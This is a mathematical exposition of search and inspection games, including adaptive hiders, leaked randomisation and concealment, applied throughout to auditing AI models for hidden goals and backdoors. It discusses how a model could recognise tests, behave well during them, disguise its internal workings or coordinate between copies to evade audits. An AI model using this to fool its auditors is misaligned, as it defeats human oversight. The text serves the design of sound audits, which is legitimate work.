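Search planners often have several sources of information that point to different places, each giving a different prior for the target's location. They usually average the priors and make one plan from the average, but they can also make a plan for each prior and average the plans. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* gives examples in which averaging the plans finds the target more often.

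Averaging the plans can do worse than planning on the averaged prior when the hider is adaptive. In one of the paper's examples, which has two regions, a source with a weight of 0.75 gives region 1 a probability of 0.99, and the other source gives it 0.17. If the detection rate is 1 in both regions and the budget is 6, planning on the averaged prior puts 3.65 units into region 1 and 2.35 into region 2, while averaging the plans puts in 4.52 and 1.48. Averaging the plans does better in the paper because the target is in region 1, where it raises the probability of detection from 0.974 to 0.989. In region 2, where an adaptive hider would put the target, it lowers that probability from 0.905 to 0.771.

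Effort depends on the logarithm of the prior, so when the searcher averages plans, a source that gives a region almost no probability has a disproportionate influence. When the searcher averages priors instead, a region's probability can't fall below the weighted contribution of the other sources. Averaging priors is therefore safer in this example, but unlike a floor, neither method guarantees any particular worst case.

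### Searching predicted regions first

A searcher who looks in one region at a time can favor some regions by searching them earlier. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) finds the best trade-offs between consistency and robustness for a searcher who has a prediction that the hider is in a certain set of regions. A plan's consistency is its longest expected search time within the predicted set, and its robustness is its longest expected search time over all regions. These correspond to prior-case and worst-case performance, but lower is now better. The prediction is only a set, so the searcher doesn't need probabilities for the regions inside it.

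Suppose first that a look never misses and takes one unit of time. The hider is in one of ten regions, and the prediction narrows this to two. A searcher who ignores the prediction and searches in random order needs 5.5 looks on average. Searching the two predicted regions first, in random order, cuts the average to 1.5 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the searcher wastes two looks and then needs an average of 4.5 more to find the hider among the other eight regions, or 6.5 in total. Using the prediction therefore reduces the average by four looks if it is right and increases it by one if it is wrong.

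To keep the average number of looks low, the searcher has to check the other eight regions in random order, because a hider who knew a fixed order could avoid being found until the tenth look by choosing the last region.

No plan can improve on this. If the hider picks each region with probability 1/10, every order of search takes 5.5 looks on average. The consistency $c$ and robustness $r$ of any plan must therefore satisfy $2c + 8r \geq 55$, and the plan above achieves exactly 55. The searcher can reach any compromise on the straight line between (5.5, 5.5) and (1.5, 6.5) by tossing a biased coin to decide which group to search first. This gives the best possible trade-off here, although tossing a coin between two plans was wasteful in the allocation game. For example, if the searcher starts with the predicted pair with probability 0.75, the expected times are 3.5 and 6.

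A vague prediction is less worth following. If it names eight of the ten regions, searching them first saves only one look on average when it is right and adds four when it is wrong. When search times differ, the tradeoff depends on the total time needed to search the predicted regions. For example, if three tests never miss and take 1, 2 and 5 days, the minimax search takes 5.875 days on average. Starting with the one-day test on a hunch saves 4.9 days if the hunch is right and adds at most 0.7 if it is wrong, while starting with the five-day test saves 0.9 and adds at most 1.5. An auditor can therefore reasonably follow a weak hunch if it is quick to check.

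### When looks can miss

If looks can miss, the searcher must decide how many times to search the predicted regions before trying the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best plans make $k$ rounds of the predicted regions, then alternate between a round of the other regions and a round of the predicted ones. The searcher can also choose randomly between $k$ and $k+1$ initial rounds. The table gives expected search times when each look succeeds half the time, for two regions with one predicted and for ten regions with two predicted.

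| Rounds of predicted regions first | Two regions: predicted | Two regions: other | Ten regions: predicted | Ten regions: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 6 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 2.125 | 7 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

The trade-off curve is now piecewise linear, and it gets steadily worse for the searcher. In the ten-region case, the first row after the minimax search saves four looks and adds one to the worst case, just as under perfect detection. The second round saves four more looks, the third saves two, and the fourth saves one, while each adds two to the worst case. The savings shrink because each round halves the chance that a hider in the predicted regions is still undetected, so the next round saves half as much. But every round delays the search for a hider anywhere else by the round's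 full length.

For each piece of the curve, some way of hiding stops the searcher from doing better. With two regions, suppose the hider uses the predicted region with probability 2/3. The searcher then needs 10/3 looks on average whether it starts with one look there or two, and no search does better against this hider. So $2c + r$ is at least 10 for every plan, and the plans (3, 4) and (2.5, 5) both reach that limit. Lidbetter draws a similar curve for two regions without a prediction, made up of the searcher's best replies to different priors.

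The last row of the table is the Bayesian sequence for a prior of 0.9 and 0.1. It makes four looks in region 1 before trying region 2. The sequence is efficient, since no plan with a worst case of 7 looks finds a hider in region 1 sooner, but it is an extreme choice. Dropping one of the four initial looks raises the average time under the prior from 2.6125 to 2.625 and lowers the worst case from 7 to 6. Dropping two raises the average to 2.75 and lowers the worst case to 5. After three failures, the odds on region 1 have fallen from 9:1 to 9:8, so the fourth look is barely worth making even for a searcher who trusts the prior, and a searcher with the slightest doubt about the prior should leave it out.

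### Why a small chance of neglect is unacceptable

People who design algorithms around predictions often randomise between the best plan if the prediction is right and the best plan without it. That works when looks never miss, because the searcher checks each predicted region once and then moves on. When looks can miss, a searcher who fully trusts the prediction keeps returning to the predicted regions and never looks anywhere else. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that mixing in this plan with any positive probability makes the worst-case expected search time infinite. Even at 1 percent, a hider elsewhere has a 1 percent chance of never being found, which is enough to make the expected time infinite.

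The searcher can trust the prediction for a long time, but must set a limit in advance. This conclusion depends on measuring performance by expected search time. If the audit instead ends on a fixed date and the payoff is the probability of detection by then, a 1 percent chance of neglecting a region lowers the probability of detection there by at most 0.01. An auditor with a deadline can tolerate that small risk, though in the allocation game, setting a minimum effort for each region would still use the effort better.

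### Between a right prediction and a wrong one

Angelopoulos and colleagues also solve a search on an infinite line, where the searcher walks back and forth from a starting point and the payoff is the distance walked divided by the hider's distance from the start. Without a hint about the hider's direction, the best guarantee is an average ratio of 4.59. If the searcher has a hint and halves the length of trips in the other direction, the best ratios are about 3.17 if the hint is right and 7.44 if it is wrong. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the problem to a full prior over positions on the line. Steve Alpern and Shmuel Gal had already found the search with the lowest expected time for such a prior, but without any guarantee if the prior was wrong.

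Plans that are optimal for these two cases may still do badly when the prediction is slightly wrong. Elenter and colleagues proved that this happens in one-way trading, where a trader sells an asset bit by bit as its price changes, using a forecast of the highest price. According to *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025), every trading rule with the best possible trade-off between the two cases is brittle, so its performance may not decline smoothly as the forecast gets worse.

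Plans with a floor don't have this problem when the error is in the prior probabilities. The overall detection probability is an average of the detection probabilities in each region, so it changes in proportion to the probability that moves between regions. With a floor of 0.5 in the four-region example, the detection probability is 0.772 if the prior is right and 0.393 if the hider always goes to region 4. If one hider in ten goes to region 4 and the rest follow the prior, the detection probability is 0.734.

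## Hiders that watch, move or choose their moment

In the games so far, the hider picks a region before the search starts and stays there. But a smuggler may watch the patrol and change routes, and a country under inspection may wait until the inspectors leave. How much this helps the hider depends on how much it knows about the search and whether it can still act on that knowledge.

The table gives the expected search time for ten identical regions when each look takes one unit of time and both sides play optimally. It first shows the case where a look in the hider's region succeeds half the time, then the case where it always succeeds.

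| What the hider knows | Can it move? | Time, detection 0.5 | Time, detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it picks a region at random | No | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| The searcher's probabilities | No | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| The exact sequence of looks | No | 15.5 | 10 |
| Each look, once it has happened | Yes, at no cost | 20 | 10 |
| The exact sequence of looks | Yes, at no cost | Infinite | Infinite |

As in the one-look game, a minimax searcher can publish the probabilities without doing any worse. Publishing them hurts only a searcher who was relying on the hider not knowing them. If the hider always used the same region out of habit and the searcher knew it, the search would take 2 looks on average at a detection probability of 0.5 per look, but only until the hider found out.

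Watching the search does not help a hider that cannot move, because it has already made its only choice. A hider that can move and knows the whole search sequence avoids every look by moving beforehand.

### Sequences that need no secrecy

Surprisingly, the third row of the table shows that at a detection probability of 0.5, the searcher can publish the exact order of looks and still hold the hider to an expected 15.5 looks. In this sequence, which Ruckle found in 1991, the searcher goes through the regions once from the tenth to the first, then from the first to the tenth in every later round.

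Region $i$ comes in position $11-i$ in the first round and in position $i$ afterwards. If the hider is there, the searcher has an even chance of finding it in the first round and otherwise finds it in a later one. The average position in the successful round is therefore $(11-i)/2 + i/2 = 5.5$ for every region. On average, one full round of ten looks fails first, so the expected total is 15.5 looks.

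Bui and colleagues showed that, for identical regions, such sequences exist exactly when the detection probability $q$ is at most 1/2. The searcher chooses between the two orders in each round so that, overall, detection is equally likely to come in a round of either kind. There are often many ways to do this, at least 64 when $q$ is 0.1. When $q$ is above 1/2, no sequence works because some region has to come last in the first round. Even if the searcher puts that region first in every later round, its average position is $qn + (1-q)$, which is more than the $(n+1)/2$ that the searcher needs.

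If look times differ but every look has the same detection probability $q$, a fixed optimal sequence exists whenever $q$ is at most $1/n$. In one of the paper's examples, three tests take 2, 2.88 and 5.12 days and each succeeds one time in five. The searcher runs them in the order 1, 2, 3, then twice in the order 2, 3, 1, and from then on in the order 3, 1, 2. The expected time to find the hider is 46.9 days wherever it is.

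Bui and colleagues want these sequences because in military searches, where lives may be at stake, a commander can find it hard to justify a decision made by rolling a die, and may regret the roll if the search goes badly. An auditor who chose tests at random could have similar trouble explaining to a regulator why they skipped the one that mattered.

But a searcher who uses a fixed sequence needs to know $q$. If the true detection probability in Ruckle's ten-region sequence is 0.9, a hider in region 1 lasts 10.2 looks on average, compared with 6.6 against a searcher who cycles through the regions from a random starting point. The random start is optimal at any $q$, so the searcher doesn't need to know $q$ to use it.

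### When part of the draw leaks

Where the searcher does need randomness, a leak of the full draw can reduce the chance of detection to zero, and a partial leak can be nearly as bad. Suppose again that the searcher has time to search three of ten regions, completely and without error, and picks them at random. This guarantees a 0.3 chance of detection. Now suppose the hider learns only whether region 1 is among the three.

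Seven times in ten, region 1 isn't searched, and the hider is safe there. Otherwise the hider goes to one of the other nine regions, where the searcher has only two searches left. The chance of detection drops to 0.3 × 2/9 = 0.067. A searcher who knows about the leak can recover most of the lost chance of detection by searching region 1 every time. The hider then learns nothing from the leak, and the other two searches find it with probability 2/9 = 0.222.

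*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for a defender who protects some of several targets and an attacker who picks one to strike. In one example, the defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if that target is guarded and loses 2 if it is unguarded. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. With no leak, the defender does best by guarding each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 0.

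Then the attacker learns whether target 1 has a guard. The same four probabilities can now give very different results, depending on which targets the defender guards together.

| How the defender places the guards | Defender's result with the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | −4/3 |
| All six pairs, with the same probability for each target | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, and one of the others at random | −1/3 |

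In the first row, an attacker who learns that target 1 is guarded can infer that targets 3 and 4 are open. The last row shows the defender's best plan, which puts the second guard at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at each of the others with probability 2/9. Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, but manageable if only a few targets can leak. An auditor who always runs the same tests together has the same problem as the defender in the first row, because a model that recognises one test can predict the rest.

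A hider can also learn the seeker's route while the search is under way. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route*, the hider sees the first part of the route and may then move a treasure once, for a penalty, to a place the seeker hasn't visited. In the numerical examples, the hider gains less if the penalty is large or if it sees the route late, and a seeker who expects the move can limit the gain.

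Some simple ways of randomising a search can be much more vulnerable than others to a hider that watches and moves. Suppose there are ten regions and a look always finds a hider who is there. Against a hider that stays put, a fixed cyclic order with a random starting point, a coin toss between a fixed order and its reverse, and a completely random order all take 5.5 looks on average. Now let the hider see the first look and move once, at no cost, to a region that the searcher hasn't tried. With the random starting point, the first look reveals the rest of the order, so the hider moves to the last region and the average rises to 9.1. With the coin toss, it rises to 10. With the completely random order, it stays at 5.5 because the first look doesn't reveal which of the other nine regions comes next.

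### Announcing a plan when interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, the searcher should use the same plan whether the hider sees the searcher's probabilities before choosing or both sides choose at the same moment. This helps because the searcher often can't tell which is the case. But if an attacker's gains don't exactly equal the defender's losses, the game is not zero-sum, and a player who announces a strategy first may want a different one from a player who can't.

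*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that the difference between announcing a plan and moving at the same time as the attacker usually disappears when a defender is protecting targets. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every plan that is best to announce is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move at once. The defender can then use such a plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

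Their counterexample has one guard who covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares mainly about the first two. The defender's payoff from a strike on target 1 is 10 if it is covered and 9 if not, while a strike on target 2 gives −2 or −3. If the defender covers the first pair only half the time, an attacker who watches will still choose target 1, which gives the defender 9.5 on average. Without an announcement this plan is not stable, because covering the first pair more often would always raise the defender's payoff slightly. The attacker therefore expects full cover there and strikes target 2, leaving the defender with −2. A guard who could protect target 2 alone would remove the conflict.

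An auditor can normally drop one test from a bundle, so the condition seems easy to meet. The other assumption, that the attacker can strike only one target, is more doubtful, because a model with several hidden behaviours might be closer to an attacker that can strike several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues simulated games with such attackers and found that in a fairly large share of them the best announced plan was not an equilibrium plan.

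### A hider that sees every look

Norris introduced his game with a story about a moonshiner who runs an illegal still in the hills of Tennessee. A federal agent searches one area each day. Spies tell the moonshiner where the agent looked. The moonshiner can move the still at night, but loses some production by doing so. The agent wants to minimize the moonshiner's total profit.

Suppose first that moving is free. The evader then knows everything except the searcher's next choice, so the searcher should make that choice afresh every time. Let each look go to region $i$ with probability $y_i = v/q_i$, as in the one-look game, where $v = 1/\sum_j (1/q_j)$. Every look then succeeds with probability $v$, wherever the evader is and whatever it has seen, so the search takes $1/v$ looks on average. The average look takes $\sum_i y_i t_i = v\sum_i t_i/q_i$. Multiplying the two gives an expected search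 time of

$$\frac{1}{v}\cdot v\sum_i \frac{t_i}{q_i} = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{q_i}.$$

The evader can guarantee the same amount. Let $M$ be the sum, and suppose the evader chooses a region afresh before every look, picking region $i$ with probability $t_i/(q_i M)$. A look in region $i$ then succeeds with probability $t_i/M$ and takes time $t_i$. The searcher's chance of success per unit of time is therefore $1/M$ in every region, so the searcher cannot find the evader in less than $M$ on average, whatever the order of looks.

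As Clarkson and Lin note, $M$ is also an upper limit for a hider that stays put, because it has fewer options. For ten identical regions with a detection probability of 0.5, the expected time is 20 for the moving evader and 15.5 for one that stays put. For $n$ identical regions, the ratio is

$$\frac{n/q}{n/q-(n-1)/2} = \frac{1}{1-\dfrac{q(n-1)}{2n}},$$

which is always below 2, because $q$ is at most 1 and $(n-1)/n$ is less than 1. With ten regions, it is 1.05 at a detection probability of 0.1 and 1.82 at a detection probability of 1. An evader that watches and moves is therefore a nuisance but not a disaster, provided that the searcher randomises every look. Against a fixed schedule, the same evader is safe forever.

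Moving usually carries some penalty for the evader. Norris solved part of the game for three identical regions, with a penalty for each move subtracted from the evader's payoff. If the penalty equals $m$ looks, and $m$ is at most 1, the value of the game is $3/q - 2m/3$. At a detection probability of $q = 0.5$, this is 6 for $m = 0$ and 5.33 for $m = 1$, compared with 5 if the evader can't move. If $m$ is more than 2, the evader should stay where it is.

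The penalty for moving, $m$, also changes how the searcher should search. After a failed look, an evader elsewhere would like to slip into the region the searcher has just left. A higher penalty makes this less attractive, so the searcher has less need to search the same region again. For $m$ up to 1, the best plan is to repeat the last region with probability $(1-m)/(3-m)$ and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. The chance of a repeat falls from one third at $m = 0$ to zero at $m = 1$. For $m$ above 1 the strategies become complicated, and Norris thought that efficient exact solutions for more regions were a remote prospect.

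The searcher's plan for free moves still works when moving carries a penalty of any size, though it may not be the best plan. Norris points out that it also covers evaders who join the game late or stop for a while. Each look has the same chance of catching an active evader, so the limit applies to the evader's active time. An evader that shuts down for a year may last a year longer, but it gains nothing during that year.

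A language model that auditors test in separate conversations usually remembers nothing from one to the next, so it is more like a hider that stays put. An agent that keeps notes between tests, or copies of a model that can leave each other messages, might be able to play Norris's game.

### A hider that can wait

Norris's evader is always breaking the rules somewhere, but the inspectee in Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1962) may also comply. The inspector can examine only a fixed number of events, such as items coming off an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspectee knows how many inspections are left and can wait for a good moment to cheat.

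There are $n$ periods and $m$ inspections, and the inspectee can violate the treaty at most once. In Hohzaki's statement of the game, the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 1 if a violation goes uninspected, and gets nothing if the inspectee complies. Let $I(n,m)$ be the value to the inspector. It satisfies the recurrence

$$I(n,m) = \operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix} I(n-1,m-1) & 1 \\ I(n-1,m) & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

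where val means the value of the game with these payoffs. The inspector chooses the top row to inspect in the current period and the bottom row to save the inspection, while the inspectee chooses the left column to comply for now and the right column to violate. With no inspections left, the inspectee violates safely, so $I(n,0) = -1$. With an inspection for every remaining period, the inspectee complies throughout, and the value is 0.

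Two periods and one inspection give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability $p$, the expected result is $-p$ when the inspectee complies in that period and $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$ when it violates. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, which gives a value of −1/3. The inspectee should also violate in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector waits with probability 2/3 because inspecting in the first period leaves the second uninspected.

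Overall, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine, the inspectee gets away with one four times in nine, and no violation happens the other four times. If the inspectee couldn't see the visits, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability. A violation would then be as likely to fail as to succeed, so the value would be 0. Letting the inspectee see the visits therefore lowers the inspector's expected payoff by a third of a unit.

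The recurrence has the general solution

$$I(n,m) = -\binom{n-1}{m}\bigg/\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}.$$

If the visits were secret, the inspector would spread them at random and catch a violation with probability $m/n$. The value would then be $2m/n - 1$, or 0 if that is positive, since the inspectee would comply.

| Inspections in ten periods | Value if the inspectee sees the visits | Value if the visits are secret |
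|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.818 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.477 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −0.197 | 0 |

Secrecy hardly matters with a single inspection, but five inspections deter every violation only if they are secret. A company that audits only some of its model releases would face a similar problem if the hider could tell when the audit budget had run out.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the game to an inspectee who plans several violations, such as repeated thefts of the material for a nuclear bomb. The best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee has in mind or has already carried out. This is fortunate, because an inspector who stayed at home would have no way of knowing. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from it.

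Von Stengel also treats the case, first proposed by Michael Maschler, in which the inspector's real aim is compliance and both sides would prefer no violation to a caught one. Suppose that the inspector loses 0.5 from a caught violation and still loses 1 from an uncaught one, and that the inspectee's payoffs are as before. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector loses 2/3 on average if both sides choose at the same time.

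Now suppose the inspector announces the inspection probability of one third and uses a randomising device that the inspectee can verify. The inspectee gains nothing by violating in the first period, and a slightly higher probability would make it strictly prefer to comply. It therefore waits, and violates only if the inspector has already used up the inspection. Publishing the probabilities halves the inspector's expected loss, to 1/3, whereas in a zero-sum game it would neither hurt nor help. The announcement has to be binding, because an inspector who expected compliance in the first period would rather save the inspection for the second.

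### Searching many times

Customs officers and auditors search repeatedly and can learn from earlier rounds. Suppose that the hider chooses a region afresh in each round, the searcher always finds the hider when looking in the right region, and the searcher learns after each round where the hider was. A searcher who always looks where the hider has been most often will never find a hider that knows this rule, because the hider can work out the next look and go somewhere else. Over $T$ rounds, the hider must still have used one of the $n$ regions at least $T/n$ times, so a searcher who looked only in that region would have found the hider at least $T/n$ times.

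Regret here is the number of additional finds the searcher would have made by always searching the best single region. The searcher can limit it by choosing regions at random, with a mild preference for those where the hider has been more often. In each round, the searcher chooses region $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the hider was there and $\eta$ is a small positive number.

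The sum of these weights starts at $n$. If the searcher had probability $p$ of looking in the right region, the round multiplies the sum by $1 + p(e^{\eta}-1)$, which is at most $e^{\eta p + \eta^2/8}$. Write $F$ for the total of these probabilities over all rounds, which is the expected number of finds. After $T$ rounds the sum is at most $n\,e^{\eta F + T\eta^2/8}$. It is also at least $e^{\eta N_{\max}}$, the weight of the region that the hider used most. Taking logarithms and setting $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln n/T}$ gives

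$$F \;\ge\; N_{\max} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln n}.$$

The bound holds even if the hider knows the rule and has seen every earlier look, as long as it can't predict the current draw. With ten regions and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 34 finds. If the hider uses one region 400 times, the searcher finds it at least 366 times on average, compared with 100 for a minimax searcher. If the hider uses all regions equally, the bound guarantees only 66 finds on average, while the minimax searcher still gets 100. The maximum shortfall per round falls from 0.034 after 1,000 rounds to 0.0034 after 100,000.

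However, the rule requires the searcher to learn where the hider was even after a failed look. *Path Planning Problems with Side Observations* (2019) studies a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker checks several places per round and sees results only for those places, which slows learning. With one look per round, the smallest shortfall that any rule can guarantee grows in proportion to $\sqrt{nT}$, so a long list of regions increases the shortfall much more than in the formula above. Most auditors probably also see results only for the places they check, because nobody tells them after a clean audit what they missed. An exercise in which a colleague plants the behaviour and reveals it afterwards provides the full feedback, although the hider's habits in the exercise may not match those of a real hider.

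## When the hider can lower its visibility or leave the searched area

Every guarantee so far assumes that the searcher's list of regions is complete, and that the detection probabilities are known and stay the same whatever the hider does. A smuggler can break the first assumption by renting a warehouse that customs doesn't know about, and the second by wrapping the package in lead. An auditor probably has to worry about both problems, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could misbehave, and a model that recognises a certain kind of test could behave well during it.

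### Hiding off the list

If the hider can go to a region that isn't on the list, worst-case detection is zero, and no division of the budget changes that. The searcher can still guarantee something if only some hiders have this option. Suppose a share $u$ of hiders know of a place outside the list. They go there and are safe. The others have to stay in the listed regions, where the minimax allocation finds them with probability $1-e^{-X/S}$. As before, $X$ is the budget and $S$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the detection rates. The overall guarantee is therefore

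$$(1-u)\left(1-e^{-X/S}\right).$$

If there are ten regions with a detection rate of 1 and the budget is 20, a searcher with a complete list finds the hider with probability 0.865. If one hider in five can leave the list, the probability falls to 0.692. Doubling the budget raises it to 0.785, and no budget can raise it above 0.8. With the original budget, halving the share of hiders that can leave raises it to 0.778, almost as much as doubling the budget does. Lengthening the list can therefore be worthwhile, even though it spreads the search more thinly. If two more regions would cover half of the hiders that can now leave the list, adding them gives 0.9 × (1 − e<sup>−20/12</sup>) = 0.730, up from 0.692.

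A clean result is also weaker evidence that the model is hiding nothing. An auditor who starts out 90 percent confident of this can't get beyond 97.8 percent, however long they search the list. After a clean search with a budget of 20, the probability that a hider, if there is one, is off the list has risen from 20 to 65 percent, so searching the same ten regions further adds little.

A broad test can restore a positive guarantee. Suppose that reading random samples of a model's ordinary work finds a hider, whether or not it is on the list, at a rate of 0.05 per unit of effort. If every hider can leave the list, the searcher should put all 20 units into this test, which guarantees a 0.632 chance of detection. If only one in five can leave, the best plan is to put about 6 units into the broad test and divide the rest among the ten regions. This raises the overall chance of detection only from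 0.692 to 0.706, but it raises the chance of detecting a hider off the list from zero to 0.26.

### Cutting the detection rate

Suppose the list of regions is complete, but the hider can cut its detection rate from $a$ to $b$ in the region it chooses. With $n$ equal regions, the searcher should still divide its total effort $X$ equally, and the hider should pick a region at random and use the lower rate there. The detection probability that the searcher can guarantee falls from $1-e^{-aX/n}$ to $1-e^{-bX/n}$.

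In the ten-region example, cutting the rate from $a=1$ to $b=0.2$ lowers the guarantee from 0.865 to 0.330. To restore the guarantee to 0.865, the searcher needs $a/b$ times the budget, or 100 units instead of 20. A region missing from the list is the extreme case, with $b=0$.

Concealment may work better in some regions than in others. Suppose two regions each have a detection rate of 1, and the hider can cut the rate to 0.25, but only in region 2. With a budget of 4, a searcher who relies on the original rates puts 2 units into each region and expects to find the hider with probability 0.865. If the hider conceals itself in region 2, the probability is only 0.393. The searcher should plan with the lowest rate the hider can achieve in each region, which means putting 0.8 units into region 1 and 3.2 into region 2. This guarantees a detection probability of at least 0.551. An auditor who measured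 detection rates on hiders that weren't trying to conceal themselves would split the budget evenly and expect a detection probability of 0.865.

### When concealment has a price

Concealment often gets in the way of whatever the hider is trying to do. A moonshiner who keeps the fire low makes less smoke but also less whisky, and a model that acts on a hidden goal only rarely is harder to catch but achieves less. Suppose the hider gains 1 if it escapes detection while operating openly, but only $s$ if it escapes while concealed. With effort $x$ in its region, it expects $e^{-ax}$ in the open and $s\,e^{-bx}$ under concealment. Concealment is the better choice when

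$$x > \frac{\ln(1/s)}{a-b}.$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.2$ and $s=0.5$, this threshold is about 0.87 units per region.

| Effort in each region | Hider's better choice | Hider's expected gain | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Open | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| 0.85 | Open | 0.427 | 0.573 |
| 0.9 | Concealed | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| 2 | Concealed | 0.335 | 0.330 |
| 4 | Concealed | 0.225 | 0.551 |

A small increase in effort, from 0.85 to 0.9, cuts the chance of detection from 0.573 to 0.165. The hider's expected gain still goes down, so the search hasn't become worse. But a searcher who judged the programme by the number of hiders found would see a sharp drop, and might conclude either that the tests had stopped working or that most of the hiders had gone. With these numbers, the chance of detection doesn't fully recover until effort exceeds 4.3 units per region.

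### Camouflage that ignores the search

Lejeune, Royset and Ma, in *Multi-agent search for a moving and camouflaging target*, plan routes for up to 50 searchers looking for a target that moves at random and is undetectable in some periods. They believe no earlier search model had included such camouflage. The planner knows the probability of every path the target might take, and each path specifies the target's locations and when it is camouflaged. The target follows its path whatever the searchers do, so whether it wants to be found doesn't affect the plan. The plan is therefore Bayesian, with a prior over camouflage as well as location.

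Random camouflage hurts the searcher more when each spell of it lasts longer. Suppose the searcher looks ten times in the right region, and each look finds the target half the time if it is uncamouflaged and never if it is camouflaged. If the target uses camouflage in half of the periods, independently each time, the ten looks find it with probability 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup> = 0.944. If it uses camouflage either throughout or not at all, with equal probability, they find it with probability 0.50, and further looks add almost nothing. A hider that could anticipate each look and camouflage itself in time would escape all ten.

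### Hard to find or hard to catch

A hider may escape even after the searcher finds it. In the predator-prey game of *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*, the success probability of a look is the chance that the predator catches prey it has already found in its refuge. Auditors face a similar second step, because a suspicious answer doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal.

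Gal, Alpern and Casas (2015), in *Prey should hide more randomly when predator attacks more persistently*, found that prey should choose its refuge more randomly if repeated pursuit is likely. Suppose there are two refuges, with capture probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the predator can search one. With a single pursuit, the prey should use the safer refuge with probability 0.67. If an escape leads to a second round, this falls to 0.61, because the safer refuge protects the prey only until the next pursuit. By the same logic, if an auditor follows up every suspicious sign, the hider gains less from hiding where signs are hard to confirm.

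The players may not know the capture probabilities. Alpern and Lee solve a two-round game in which the escape probability in each of two refuges is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and neither player knows which. After an escape, both should return to the same refuge with probability 9/17, since the escape is some evidence that the refuge is a good one. The predator wins with probability 21/68, or 0.309, slightly less than the 0.3125 it would have if both players knew that the escape probability was 1/2 in both refuges. Alpern, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey*, also found that having to learn the capture probabilities favours the prey.

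Who has the information matters more. An example is the one-look game with two regions, where each detection probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3.

| Who knows the two detection probabilities | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Only the searcher | 0.292 |
| Neither player | 0.250 |
| Both players | 0.236 |
| Only the hider | 0.208 |

Measuring the detection probabilities raises the searcher's chance of detection from 0.250 to 0.292 if the searcher keeps the measurements private, but lowers it to 0.236 if the searcher publishes them. The result that an auditor can safely publish the probability of running each test in a minimax plan assumed that the hider already knew how well the tests work. If the hider doesn't know this, the auditor has a reason to keep it secret.

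### Methods with different blind spots

A searcher with only one method cannot find a hider that can defeat that method. A second method helps if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose an auditor has time either to interview a model or to examine its internal computations. The model can guard its answers or disguise its computations, but not both. The table gives the chance of detection.

| | Hider guards its answers | Hider disguises its internal workings |
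|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0 | 0.6 |
| Internal examination | 0.3 | 0 |

Neither method alone guarantees any chance of detection. This is the one-look game with methods in place of regions, so the best guaranteed chance of detection is 1/(1/0.6 + 1/0.3) = 0.2. Under optimal play, the auditor interviews one time in three, and the hider guards its answers two times in three.

An auditor who can divide the time between interviews and internal examination doesn't need a secret draw. If the detection rates are 0.6 per week for interviews and 0.3 per week for internal examination, an auditor who spends two weeks on the first and four on the second will find either kind of hider with probability $1-e^{-6/5}$, or about 0.699.

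A third method that caught both kinds of hider with probability 0.15 would not help in the one-look version, because the mixture already guarantees 0.2. If it caught both with probability 0.25, the auditor should use only that method. A better interview technique with the same blind spot, however good, could not replace the internal examination. If the hider can guard its answers and disguise its internal workings at the same time, the guarantee is zero again. An auditor choosing a new method should therefore ask what it catches that the existing ones miss, because its average success rate doesn't show this.

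### Recognising a planted flaw

In research on flaws planted in machine-learning models, the hider has far more places to choose from. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger, and as before on almost all other inputs. No auditor could test every possible input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, rather than find it in advance.

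In this game, every function gives a yes-or-no answer and belongs to a fixed class. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function and a probability distribution over inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. After seeing the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is after inspecting the function in as much detail as they like.

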